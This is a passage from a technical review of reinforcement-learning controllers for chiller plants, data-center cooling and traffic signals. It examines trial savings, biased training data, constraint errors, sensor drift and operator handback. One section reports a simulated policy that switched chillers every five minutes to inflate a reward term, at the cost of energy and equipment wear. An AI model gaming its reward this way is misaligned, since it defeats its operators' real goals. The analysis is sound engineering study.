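C has the lowest predicted power but fails the temperature test. BCOOLER then ranks A above B because the networks agree more closely about A. On 5% of steps, however, BCOOLER explored, and uncertainty counted in a candidate's favor. B would then score 480 − 40 = 440 kW and A 490 kW, so BCOOLER would be more likely to choose B. Exploration provided data about actions whose effects the networks could not yet predict well.

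Because of the daily retraining, the policy kept changing throughout the trial.

The uncertainty penalty measures only disagreement among the ten networks, so it is small if they all learn the same mistake from the same data.

BCOOLER's engineers wrote rules to set the number of chillers running and left the other settings to the learned policy. They did this because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Turning one off therefore required a two-hour forecast of whether the others could carry the load, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The reported savings come from the rules and the learned policy together.

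### What the 9% and 13% measure

In the three-month trials with daily switching, BCOOLER saved about 9% of the chiller plant's energy at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building. Because weather and building load still differed between the controllers' days, the team grouped the usable hours by outdoor temperature and load, and compared the controllers within each group. Each site's figure is the average of its groups' savings, weighted by the time spent in each group.

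Matching matters because load affects energy use much more than the choice of controller does. Suppose the baseline uses 300 kW in mild hours and 600 kW in hot ones, while RL uses 270 and 570 kW, savings of 10% and 5%. If RL runs for 70 mild hours and 30 hot ones and the baseline runs for 50 of each, their unmatched averages are 360 and 450 kW, an apparent saving of 20%. The matched estimate weights the two savings by the shares of mild and hot hours across both controllers, which gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5%, or 8%.

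The baseline was also stronger than usual, because the team had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials while preparing the sites for AI. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more in a typical plant. That is probably true, but tuning alone would provide some of the extra saving. The 9% and 13% savings are better measures of what the learned controller added than the Berkeley result, because the Berkeley baseline never used free outdoor air.

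Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. The proposed explanation is that equipment near full capacity leaves the controller few choices. Savings also grew during the trial, and the team suggests that better models, software fixes or autumn weather may have caused this. Matching compares the controllers under equal conditions, but it doesn't remove the effect of the season, because autumn adds more of the cool hours in which BCOOLER saved most and so raises the average. The growth is therefore weak evidence that the policy was learning.

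The published breakdown by weather covers 19 July to 1 November 2021, which is a wide range of conditions for a field trial but less than a full year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout," which seems right.

The team could not run ablations, tests that remove one component at a time to measure its contribution, because each version would have had to run for weeks in varied weather. The trials therefore show that the final combination of learning, rules and repairs saved energy, but not how much any one repair helped.

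The savings curve for one site is flat in August because the team paused the experiment. Luo and colleagues give no reason for the pause. The experiment later resumed, so the pause was not a rollback and shouldn't count as a failure of the policy.

### A model that ignored its own actions

The most important fault came from the historical data. The old controller followed fixed rules and rarely changed many of its settings. When the team changed an action in the networks' input and kept everything else the same, the predictions often did not change. The networks were estimating energy use from readings such as load and weather rather than from the actions that BCOOLER was supposed to choose.

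A test of prediction error would not have revealed this. Suppose a plant's power in kilowatts is

P = 100 + 0.5 × load + 10 × (44 − setpoint)

The load is in tons of cooling (one ton is about 3.5 kW), and the setpoint is in °F. If the old controller always used 44°F, the last term is always zero, so a model without it fits every record perfectly.

The problem can remain even if the setpoint varies. Suppose the old controller used 44°F at 400 tons and lowered the setpoint by one degree for every extra 100 tons. The formula P = 60 + 0.6 × load then also fits every record, but it predicts that raising the setpoint from 42 to 46°F at a fixed load would save nothing, when it would actually save 40 kW.

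The team detected the fault with sensitivity tests. Engineers worked out how the plant should respond to a change and checked this against the records. For example, in weather of similar temperature and humidity, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team then took a recorded moment, changed only the number of chillers in the input, and compared the predicted change in energy with the expected one. In another test, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up or down from 42°F.

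The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the tests into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / scale

The scale makes errors in different units comparable, and a lower score is better. This score became the main criterion for installing a new model.

The team cut the networks' input measurements from 176 to 50 to make the networks use the actions. They also divided the predictions into groups with separate inputs, since a flow prediction needs only a few readings near the pump while an energy prediction needs almost every action. These changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted to get predictions that responded better to actions.

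The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then switched to training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. They say its fixed rules had tied the pumps too closely to other conditions for a network to separate the effects. Steady temperatures caused the same difficulty in the Indiana house. A sensitivity test can also be wrong if the engineers' expectation is wrong.

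Later simulation work supports the team's decision not to rely on prediction error. Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, tested large forecasting networks on heat-pump control. They simulated each house under seven different heating plans with the same weather, then measured how well a network predicted the differences between plans:

gain = Σ(predicted deviation × true deviation) / Σ(true deviation)²

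Each deviation is the room temperature under one plan minus the average over all seven. The gain is 1 when the predicted deviations are the right size, and 0.25 when the real ones are four times as large. Longer records of ordinary operation made the networks' temperature forecasts more accurate but did not improve their gain, which approached 1 only when the records contained large, deliberate changes in heating.

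Feedback in ordinary operation helps to explain this. A controller chooses its action from the temperature, so the two vary together. Wang (2026) points out in *ThermoForce* that a model can therefore fit the data while estimating that the action has almost no effect. In Wang's simulated tests in Chicago, a thermal circuit model fitted to ordinary operating records had the lowest forecast error, 0.76°C, but its error in predicting the effect of a setpoint change was 1.36°C, nearly twice that of a model trained on deliberate changes. In Phoenix, the same type of model predicted that cooling would warm the room. Its ordinary forecasts were also poor there, so a conventional test would probably have caught the fault. The Chicago result is closer to what happened with BCOOLER.

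Occupants may not tolerate large experiments with their heating or cooling. In *Very Exciting*, Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026) avoided such experiments by training models on deliberately varied heating in 64 simulated buildings, then using them to control 32 others without any data from those buildings. This worked better than fitting a linear model to each building as it ran. Models trained on ordinary operation of the 64 buildings did not control the others satisfactorily. The approach has not yet run in a real building, and chiller plants differ from one another in more ways than the simulated buildings did.

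### Limits that were too strict or missing

Specifying BCOOLER's constraints was a different problem. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance. The team wrote the constraints with the managers and Trane, and had to revise them during the trials.

Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. Suppose one rule requires a flow of at least 2,000 gallons per minute for each running chiller, and another allows at most 3,500 in total. Each rule is reasonable, but two running chillers would need at least 4,000, so no flow satisfies both. Such faults are easy to notice because the program returns no command. The engineers traced which constraints had removed the last candidate actions and worked with Trane to correct them.

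Other constraints were stricter than the operators needed. These did not stop the program from running, so the team found them only by comparing its decisions with those of the old controller. Several times, the old controller had taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if the constraints had allowed them. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers violated them. The team and Trane relaxed these limits as well.

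All of these are reward misspecification as defined earlier, since the constraints did not match what the operators wanted. More accurate networks would not have helped, because even a network that predicts a 45°F limit perfectly will waste energy if the building needs only 47°F.

The team had considered using penalties instead of hard limits, but found it very hard to get managers to say how large the penalty for a violation should be. Hard limits don't require that judgment, although each limit still has to be correct.

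A missing constraint is more difficult to find than one that is too strict. The program still returns commands, and a comparison with the old controller helps only if someone recognizes the new behavior as harmful. Members of the same team met such a case in a simulated plant with two chillers. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) wanted a policy to share the work equally between the chillers by switching every few hours. Part of the reward measured the balance:

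h = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂) / log 2

Here p₁ and p₂ are each chiller's share of the total running time so far. The measure h is 0 if only one chiller has run and 1 if both have run equally. Under a sensible schedule, one chiller runs for the first four hours, so h stays at 0 until then. One algorithm instead learned to switch between the chillers every five minutes, which raised h almost immediately.

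The reward weights favored rapid switching, since the balance term was worth up to 30 points in each step and the energy term at most 4. Rapid switching earned a higher total reward than a two-level controller that ran each chiller for hours, even though the two-level controller used 10% less energy. On real equipment, rapid switching would also damage the chillers. The researchers had tried penalizing frequent switching directly, but the algorithms then struggled to learn any useful behavior.

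In the real plants, BCOOLER's two-hour limit prevented rapid switching, even if it would have earned more reward. The limit existed because the engineers already knew about this kind of wear. For unforeseen risks, the plants depended on people watching the controller and on the building management system's own safety checks.

### Bad readings and a changing plant

Before the trials, the team found missing data, impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors that kept repeating one reading. Some sensors used different units from the constraints. For example, if the water must be no warmer than 45°F and a sensor reports 10°C, a program that compares only the numbers will accept the reading, even though 10°C is 50°F.

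The engineers recalculated some of the faulty values from other measurements and dropped the rest from the training data. They made a checklist of the problems they found at the first site, which made the work at the second much quicker. During live control, the software filled short gaps in the data with recent readings and checked automatically for many other errors. But it missed some, which the team discovered only by watching BCOOLER's performance closely or after the plant had returned to ordinary control.

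Sensor drift was more gradual. When a single chiller is running, the water leaving it should have nearly the same temperature as the water in the common supply pipe. The team plotted the two sensors' readings against each other and found a difference that changed over time. At one point, recalibrating the chiller sensors made the difference jump.

Bad sensor readings are integration faults, but repairing the sensor can cause distribution shift, because the networks then receive readings unlike those they learned from. Cleaning a chiller has a similar effect. The software that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands also changed several times during the trials, so the same action could have a different effect from one week to the next.

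Daily retraining helps the networks adapt to such changes, though perhaps slowly. BCOOLER runs on alternating days, so in two months it collects about 30 days of its own data, or 8,640 examples. Its first day of operation after a repair adds 288 more, about 3% of the new total. Unless training gives recent data more weight or some measurement reveals the change, the networks will mostly reflect the old equipment for weeks.

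### A 47°F setpoint and a 45°F limit

BCOOLER could compensate for some sensor errors. In one example, the supply water could be no warmer than 45°F, and the policy aimed for that limit. Each chiller controlled its water with its own sensor, which read 2°F higher than the sensor in the common pipe, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a reading of 43°F in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to send a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F.

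This required no special calibration. The networks had learned from experience which pipe temperature followed each setpoint, and predicted that 47°F would satisfy the limit. A rule that set the chiller to the limit itself would have cooled the water two degrees more than necessary.

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to miscalibration, and the correction is useful if the chiller's sensor is the faulty one. If the pipe's sensor is wrong instead, BCOOLER sees exactly the same readings, but the water is too warm:

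| | Chiller sensor reads 2°F too high | Pipe sensor reads 2°F too low |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller reading | 47°F | 47°F |
| Pipe reading | 45°F | 45°F |
| Actual water temperature | 45°F | 47°F |
| Result | Limit met, less energy used | Limit exceeded by 2°F, no alarm |

The controller can't distinguish these cases using only the two readings. To distinguish them, an engineer would need a third thermometer or a reason to trust one sensor more than the other. Even accurate sensors may give slightly different readings because they measure the water at different places.

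The correction can also hide a fault that is getting worse. If the chiller's sensor keeps drifting upward, BCOOLER can keep raising the setpoint, and the pipe reading will stay normal. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) cites research in which a control loop masked the signs of a temperature-sensor fault or moved them elsewhere. When someone recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the old setpoint of 47°F will produce water at 47°F until the controller adapts.

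How much a sensor error matters depends on the plant and the controller. Saad Saoud simulated the ventilation of 20 rooms with simple threshold rules. When sensor drift was eight times normal, the controller's action differed from that of a controller with perfect information on 7% of steps, but air quality, comfort and energy use barely changed. Yang, Lin and Zhang found larger effects with a controller that adjusts to faults, in *Performance of Fully Fault Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Chilled Water Plants*. The controller handled small errors in the chilled-water sensor, but an error of +4°C raised energy use by as much as 16.8%. When the sensor for the air supplied to the rooms read too low, the controller did not identify the error, and the plant ran unsafely for all 168 hours of the test.

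A simple precaution would be to record the difference between the setpoint BCOOLER sends and the resulting temperature. A steady difference of 2°F may be harmless, but a growing one is a reason to check the sensors. The controller could keep saving energy in the meantime, as long as an independent measurement confirmed that the water was cold enough.

### How control returned to the old rules

The baseline controller controlled the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant accepted them only after an operator had switched on AI control in the building management system.

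Control returned automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if a software bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing an action. The AI team or Trane could also switch it off manually if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to switch it back on before AI control could resume.

This arrangement protects the plant even when the cause of the problem is unknown. It also helps with diagnosis, because an unexpected handback prompts engineers to look for bad data or conflicting limits. But the automatic rules detect only violations that the sensors and constraints can reveal. Neither rule would react to the faulty pipe sensor in the table above, or to a model that ignored its actions and only wasted energy.

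Luo and colleagues do not report how often each kind of handback occurred or how long it lasted. The trials therefore show that the team could hand back control, but not how much attention the system would need from an ordinary building's staff.

### What a simulator would have changed

BCOOLER did not learn in a simulator, so these faults are not strictly sim-to-real failures, but similar ones could affect a policy that did. A simulator built from the old controller's records could have been just as insensitive to the actions, and a policy trained in it would have carried that error into the plant. Even a policy trained in a perfect simulator would have needed the same constraints and relied on the same sensors.

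A good simulator would have helped most with the lack of varied data. Real plants allow little experimentation, and Chervonyi and colleagues note that facility operators usually want a controller to stop exploring and start saving energy as soon as possible. In a simulator, the team could have tried every number of pumps without affecting anyone in the building. They could also have checked before the trial whether the constraints ever left the controller with no permitted action. But they would not have learned from the simulator that a limit was stricter than the operators needed, and it would have included sensor drift only if someone had programmed it in.

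Simulation can also be slow. In Wong and colleagues' experiments with Chervonyi's simulator, each five-minute step took 20 to 40 seconds on average, so simulating a year in sequence would take 24 to 49 days. The experiments used about 14 million processor-core hours. To match a particular plant closely, the constants in the chiller equations also need tuning, which again requires measurements from the real equipment.

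## Data center cooling: company reports and production trials

The controller in the chiller-plant trials was developed from a system Google had built for its own data centers. Cooling matters more there than in an office, because servers give off heat day and night and can slow down or be damaged if they get too warm. Several operators have nonetheless let learned controllers run live cooling equipment. Some have published only announcements, which give a headline saving but few of the measurements behind it. Others have allowed technical papers, where readers can check the baseline, the length of the test and what the saving is a percentage of.

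Even in the technical literature, only a minority of studies include live tests. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 used only simulation, while five ran tests on physical hardware or in a working facility. The counts are rough because a single coder classified each paper from its abstract.

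### From advice to control at Google

In July 2016, Evans and Gao announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that machine learning had cut the energy Google used for cooling by up to 40%. At this stage the system only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and carried out. Neural networks trained on historical sensor data predicted how efficient the building would be under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would break a limit.

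The networks' measure of efficiency was power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Evans and Gao equate the 40% cut with a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. Suppose a data center's servers use 100 MWh and everything else uses 12 MWh, including 4.5 MWh for cooling. Cutting cooling energy by 40% saves 1.8 MWh, which is 15% of the overhead but only 1.6% of the building's electricity.

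The published evidence is a graph of one "typical day of testing". PUE dropped sharply when the team turned the recommendations on and jumped back when they turned them off, so the changes that day were probably not a coincidence. But one day can't show how the system would perform over a year, and the announcement doesn't give the number of test days. It also describes 40% as both an upper limit and a consistent result.

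Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining the method. Four years later, Le, Wang and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) that Google had released no technical details. Luo and colleagues' paper on the chiller plants helps explain the method but doesn't verify the savings in data centers.

By August 2018, the system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centers. According to Gamble and Gao, operators had learned from its recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but carrying them out took too much effort, so they had asked whether the system could act on its own.

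The developers list eight safeguards. Four are the double check of limits, the automatic failover, the backup rules and the operators' override. The software also discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently, and the cloud software and the site stay in constant communication. The system monitors for broken limits, and during a failover it transfers control smoothly to avoid sudden changes.

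The operators' job therefore changed from approving each action to setting the limits and deciding when to take over from the AI. Gamble and Gao also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. They report no failures but give no count of failovers or overrides, so readers can't tell how often the safeguards were needed.

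The reported improvement grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, measured in kilowatts per ton of cooling against the site's performance before AI control. The developers credit the growth to additional training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. They may be right, but weather, repairs and equipment changes could also have contributed, and a comparison with past years can't separate those effects from the effect of more data. Switching between controllers daily, as Luo and colleagues did, would have been a stronger test.

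### Three hours of exploration on a live server floor

A separate Google team described a different controller in more detail in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018). This controller managed the air on one large server floor. Dozens of cooling units blow hot air from the servers over coils carrying cold water and return it to the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw air. Each unit has a fan and a water valve.

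The floor's baseline was a set of PID controllers, one per cooling unit. A PID controller corrects an error according to its size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Because each controller acted alone, some units could run at full capacity while others did little. The new controller chose all the fan speeds and valve positions together. It used a form of MPC with a learned model, an approach the team also calls model-based RL.

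The model predicts the next temperatures and pressures from the last five time steps, each 30 seconds long:

x[t] = Σ Aₖ x[t−k] + Σ Bₖ u[t−k] + C d[t−1], for k = 1 to 5

Here x is the list of temperatures and air pressures, u is the list of fan speeds and valve positions, and d lists the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water, which the controller can't change. The matrices A, B and C contain the coefficients to be learned. The team set most of these coefficients to zero in advance, because each cooling unit directly affects only nearby sensors.

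To learn the rest, the controller moved every fan and valve at random for three hours:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v))

The random step v was limited in size, and the minimum and maximum kept each setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. Suppose a fan may run between 40% and 80% and change by up to 2 percentage points per step. After an hour, it will typically have drifted about 13 points from where it started, unless it reaches a limit first. Three hours give only 360 steps, but units in similar positions shared coefficients, so the model could learn from all of them together.

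The team then tested whether exploration was necessary by training the same type of model on three sets of data and letting each version control the floor for about a day. The table gives the average value of the objective each controller was designed to minimize, measured only when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Average control cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
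| One week of records from the PID controllers | 117.9 |
| Three hours under a controller that always took the apparently best action | 140.4 |

The week of PID records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration, but the controller trained on it cost more to run and missed its targets more often. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed temperature above the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship and ignore the valve. Luo and colleagues later had the same problem in their chiller plants, but the evidence here is more direct because the floor and the control method stayed the same while the training data changed. The water was somewhat warmer during the third test, but the controller used in that test also cost the most to run when the team compared similar conditions.

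MPC's performance relative to the PID controllers depended on conditions. The team ran MPC for one day with the same type of temperature target and compared it with a week of PID control.

| Incoming water | Server load | PID cost | MPC cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5°C or cooler | Up to 70% of maximum | 95.3 | 106.4 | 12% higher |
| Warmer | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | 3% lower |
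| 20.5°C or cooler | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | 23% lower |
| Warmer | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | 31% lower |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 | 18% lower |

The saving in dollars was only 6%. The formula the controller minimizes squares each setting's distance from its minimum, so it heavily penalizes uneven work. If one unit runs 60 points above its minimum and another runs at its minimum, the formula gives 3,600. If both run 30 points above, the total is the same and the formula gives 1,800, but the real bill doesn't fall by half. Lazic and colleagues found this mild case of reward misspecification by calculating the bill separately.

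Another version controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly and cost 9.3% less than PID. The team attributes the potential saving of about 9% partly to joint control and partly to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures, so some of the saving came from a change in the target, as in the Indiana house. The tests were short, and the team says a precise figure would need longer ones.

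*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Lazic and colleagues as criticizing Google's 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The Lazic paper contains no such criticism and describes DeepMind's work as a demonstration that machine learning can improve PUE.

### Two server rooms in China

The most detailed production trial of offline RL took place in a commercial data center in China that runs servers for a large video-sharing website. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies without a simulator on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms. Every five minutes, a policy set the fan speeds and valve openings of up to 11 cooling units.

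The reward for each step is

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σ ln(1 + exp(Tc − 25)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σ ln(1 + exp(Tl − ρ))

The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive, f is a fan's speed, o is a valve's opening, and Tc is a cold-aisle temperature in °C. Tl is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, ρ is the limit on that temperature, and each β is a weight. The logarithm makes the temperature penalty start gradually. The penalty is about 0.13 when an aisle is at 23°C, 0.69 at the 25°C limit and 2.13 at 27°C, so the reward favors cooling the aisle before it reaches the limit.

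The first term contains a cube because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Coordinating the fans can therefore save power. Suppose two fans run at full speed and two at 60%. If airflow is proportional to speed, running all four at 80% moves the same amount of air with 16% less power. Separate PID controllers cannot find this arrangement.

Offline RL has to avoid actions that look good only because the records contain little evidence about them. The team used two restraints. The first penalizes the policy for moving far from the recorded actions. The second uses a pair of models, one that predicts the next state and one that works backward from it:

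inconsistency = ‖f(s, a) + g(s + f(s, a), a)‖²

In this formula, f is the predicted change after action a, and g is the predicted change when time runs backward. If f predicts that an aisle warms by 0.3°C, g should predict a fall of 0.3°C from the warmer state, so that the two cancel. A large inconsistency suggests that the models are unreliable in that situation, so training steers the policy away from it. The actual method makes this comparison using a compressed representation of the state and action. Agreement between the models doesn't prove that either is right, since both learned from the same records.

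The data center's operator at first let the team control only four units per room. After those tests succeeded, the team expanded its control to six units and then to all of them. The policies ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits.

The team measured the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use. In the first room, this was 4.3–4.4% under PID control on two days in May and 3.4% when the policy controlled every unit in November. In the second, it fell from 6.0% to about 4.9%. These are the largest reported savings, but the policy had full control for only 24 hours in the first room and 55 hours in the second, and the baseline measurements were six months old. Separate before-and-after comparisons that autumn also showed a clear drop when control switched to the policy,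 so seasonal differences probably don't explain the whole result.

A longer comparison covered four units in the second room. The policy ran for 14 days in June and PID control ran for 14 days in July. The policy used less cooling energy than PID control at every server load, and both kept the cold aisles below 25°C. In another comparison, the PID controllers made a short series of drastic changes to fans and valves, but the policy did not.

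These percentages cover the cooling units in the server rooms, not the chillers and pumps that supply their cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the valves a little, which could have increased the energy used by the chillers and pumps. The team checked for this and found no significant change in pump speed or water temperature. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but the check covered only two days in each room and did not measure the chillers' energy use. In both rooms, the saving under full control equals roughly 1% of the servers' electricity use.

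The team also used a small test bed to try methods too risky for the production rooms. It had 22 servers and one cooling unit, with a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. Two other RL algorithms used less energy there but let the cold aisle exceed the limit. Zhan and colleagues call these algorithms aggressive, which describes their behavior but doesn't explain it.

The team also used the test bed to check its reward weights. Multiplying the cold-aisle penalty by five or ten caused no violations and changed energy use only slightly. This is a useful test for reward misspecification, because a policy is risky to install if a small change in a penalty weight sharply changes its behavior. But each test lasted only six hours, and none used a weaker penalty.

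To prevent sudden changes, the software averages the policy's last five outputs to produce each command. This also slows the response to a jump in the servers' load. Even if the policy immediately outputs a higher level of cooling, the first command includes only a fifth of the increase, and the full increase takes another 20 minutes.

### Meta's simulator

*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024) describes a simulator-trained policy that has set the supply airflow in one of the company's data center regions since 2021. This suggests that such policies can work in production, at least for a simpler task, although Zhan and colleagues argue that data center simulators have such large sim-to-real gaps that policies trained in them are hardly usable.

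Most of Meta's data centers at the time used outdoor air for cooling and evaporated water to cool or humidify that air when necessary. The building management system used a few readings, such as server load and cold-aisle temperature, to calculate how much air to supply. Supplying less air saves fan energy, and in hot or dry weather it also saves water because there is less air to cool or humidify.

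The training program started from recorded conditions, tried different airflow settings in a physics-based simulator, and kept the settings that scored best. It then trained the policy on those examples. The simulator could also generate conditions that had never occurred at the site.

Before the policy's results appeared, Meta (2022) published a test of the simulator on a winter storm in Texas in February 2021. Temperatures stayed below freezing for ten days and fell to −2°F. The simulator received the starting conditions, then only the outdoor conditions, server load and two setpoints for the next 15 days. Its average error in supply air temperature was 0.5°F. On 24 random dates from the same year, the error was 1.3°F, which is probably a better guide to its usual accuracy.

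The policy changes the airflow, so the prediction it relied on most is how much warmer the cold aisles become when the fans slow down. Meta gives no error for that prediction, and its supply air temperature figures don't directly test it. An ordinary control loop holds the supply air near its setpoint in both the building and the simulator, so the two temperatures should be close even if parts of the model are wrong.

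Meta reports that the pilot cut supply fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Under the cube rule, fan power is proportional to the cube of airflow, so a 20% cut in power requires only about 7% less airflow. Meta also reports that temperatures "never went out of spec". It shows one week of airflow settings and a temperature chart, but doesn't say how many buildings were included, how many overrides occurred or how it calculated the baseline.

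The chart compares the policy's airflow with the original setpoint from the building management system. If that setpoint is what the old formula would have calculated at the same moment, it may be too high a baseline, and the reduction in airflow may be overstated. Less air can make the aisles slightly warmer, and the old formula would then calculate a higher setpoint than if it had been in control all along. Alternating between the two controllers for a few weeks would show whether the baseline is too high.

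After the pilot, Meta was extending the method to its existing data centers in 2024, and *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (Meta, 2026) reports that it has since reached the air-cooled data centers in the fleet. The article repeats the pilot's savings but gives no figure for the wider deployment. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers cool their servers with liquid, so a policy that sets airflow would have to change before it could control their cooling.

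### Hot, humid air in Singapore

Le and colleagues worked on cooling with outdoor air in Singapore, where this is harder because the average temperature is about 27°C and the humidity can approach 100% around rainfall. Moisture and air pollutants together can corrode the servers. The researchers therefore mix some of the servers' hot exhaust into the incoming air. This lowers the relative humidity, because warm air can hold more water, but it also makes the air hotter. The policy has to set the airflow, the share of exhaust and the amount of extra cooling.

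To avoid overheating servers during training, the team trained the policy in a simulator rather than on the equipment. The simulator used neural networks to predict temperature, humidity and power use, and the team checked these predictions against data from a test bed with real servers before training the policy. They then used the recorded data to compare the policy with MPC and simple threshold rules. The results are promising, but they don't come from live control, so they don't yet show how the policy would handle the networks' prediction errors.

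It does include a reward problem that the team found before installation. Their first version used fixed penalties for air that was too hot or too humid, and they found that such a policy may learn to minimize only energy use or only violations. The invented cold room had the same weakness. The second version adjusts the penalty during training. The usual rule is

new penalty = max(0, old penalty + η × (violations − allowed violations))

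where η controls the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises while there are too many violations and falls when there are fewer than allowed. An engineer then has to specify an acceptable level of violations instead of guessing its price, but the rule depends on the simulator to count violations correctly.

### Savings with different denominators

The reported savings can't be ranked, because each is a percentage of something different.

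| Source | What the system set | Evidence from live operation | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Plant settings, through operators | Graph of one day | Up to 40% of cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Plant settings, directly | Performance curve over several months | About 30% of energy per ton of cooling |
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and valves on a server floor | About a day per version, against a week of PID | 6–9% of the floor's cooling cost |
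| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in two rooms | Over 2,000 hours | 14–21% of the cooling units' energy, relative to server energy |
| Meta | Supply airflow | Averages from a pilot begun in 2021 | 20% of fan energy and 4% of water |

Google's 40% saving and Meta's 20% saving might be similar or very different amounts of electricity, depending on how much each site used for cooling and fans. The smaller figures from Lazic and colleagues are more informative than Google's larger ones because readers can see when the old controllers did better.

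None of these five accounts describes a server room overheating under a learned controller. Zhan and colleagues and Meta both say that temperatures stayed within limits, while the two Google announcements report no incidents. The accounts are good evidence that learned controllers can run this equipment safely for long periods, but, like the published building trials, they can't show how often such projects fail.

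### Checks before a command goes live

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite surveys in which the share of operators who trust AI with these decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute much of the decline to concern about new points of failure and decisions that nobody can explain. To address this, they test each proposed action in a digital twin, a simulator continually updated with measurements from the real system.

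The twin uses new sensor data to correct its estimate of the current state and adjust its parameters. Several policies trained beforehand in the twin then output candidate actions. The twin simulates the result of each action and checks it against temperature limits and other requirements. The software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one. For example, if a policy outputs a fan speed of 30% and the lowest safe speed is 40%, the software raises it to 40%. Before the best candidate goes to the equipment, an engineer can review it, change it, or choose a more cautious policy.

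In case studies of a real data center's cooling system, Zhang and colleagues report savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control while meeting service requirements. Google's headline figures are far higher, but the baselines and equipment differ, so the gap doesn't show that the extra checks reduced the savings.

Testing in a twin can catch a policy that behaves badly in unfamiliar weather or provides too little cooling. It is less useful when the twin itself is wrong. If the twin underestimates how fast an aisle warms, a policy trained in it will supply too little air and still pass testing there. Continual updating helps only if the measurements reveal the error. Data from Google's server floor showed that a model can learn very little about what the valves do from a week of steady operation, and a twin fitted to similar data would have the same problem. A drifting sensor could also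 make the twin's parameters less accurate.

The theory behind the framework shows how demanding the accuracy requirement is. Zhang and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on offline RL to limit how far a model can overstate a policy's total reward:

overstatement ≤ [2R/(1 − γ)] × D + [2γR/(1 − γ)²] × α

R is the largest reward in one step, γ is the discount factor, D measures errors in the assumed starting conditions, and α is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action. If γ is 0.99, D is zero and α is 0.01, the limit is 198R, almost twice the largest total reward any policy could earn (100R). An error of one percentage point therefore makes the guarantee useless, although the actual overstatement may be much smaller.

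Practical tests are likely to be more convincing. As with building simulators, engineers could check the twin against data from deliberate changes to the real equipment, as long as they don't also use that data to calibrate it. They could also evaluate a policy in a different model from the one it was trained in. Expert approval adds an independent judgment, but having an engineer review a new command every few minutes would bring back the workload that led Google's operators to ask for automatic control.

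## Traffic signals: trials on real streets

Few learned signal controllers have been tested on real streets. A trial needs the city's approval, has to work through a roadside controller with its own safety rules, and affects everyone who uses the junction, whereas a cooling trial usually needs the consent of just one building owner.

Published accounts from Europe and North America describe three systems in which RL helped to run real signals. DALI controlled three junctions in Richardson, Texas. A system from a Fraunhofer research institute controlled one junction in Lemgo, Germany. The British company VivaCity has run trials of its system in Greater Manchester, Cambridge and Peterborough. Together they cover about 20 junctions, most of them in Greater Manchester. There may be other trials, especially in Asia, so this count is a minimum.

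Even so, VivaCity's work contradicts several statements by researchers. In 2022, Chen and colleagues wrote that RL signal controllers "have never been deployed". But VivaCity's system went live in early 2020 and was controlling three neighboring junctions in Salford by September, according to Traffic Technology Today (2020). Lemgo's team also described its junction as the first in the world under RL control. According to the final report of KIVI, a research project in Ingolstadt that ended in 2024, the project's RL controller was the first its developers knew of that was meant for real use. These teams seem not to have known about each other's work. VivaCity presented its trials at industry conferences and in the trade press, where researchers may not have looked.

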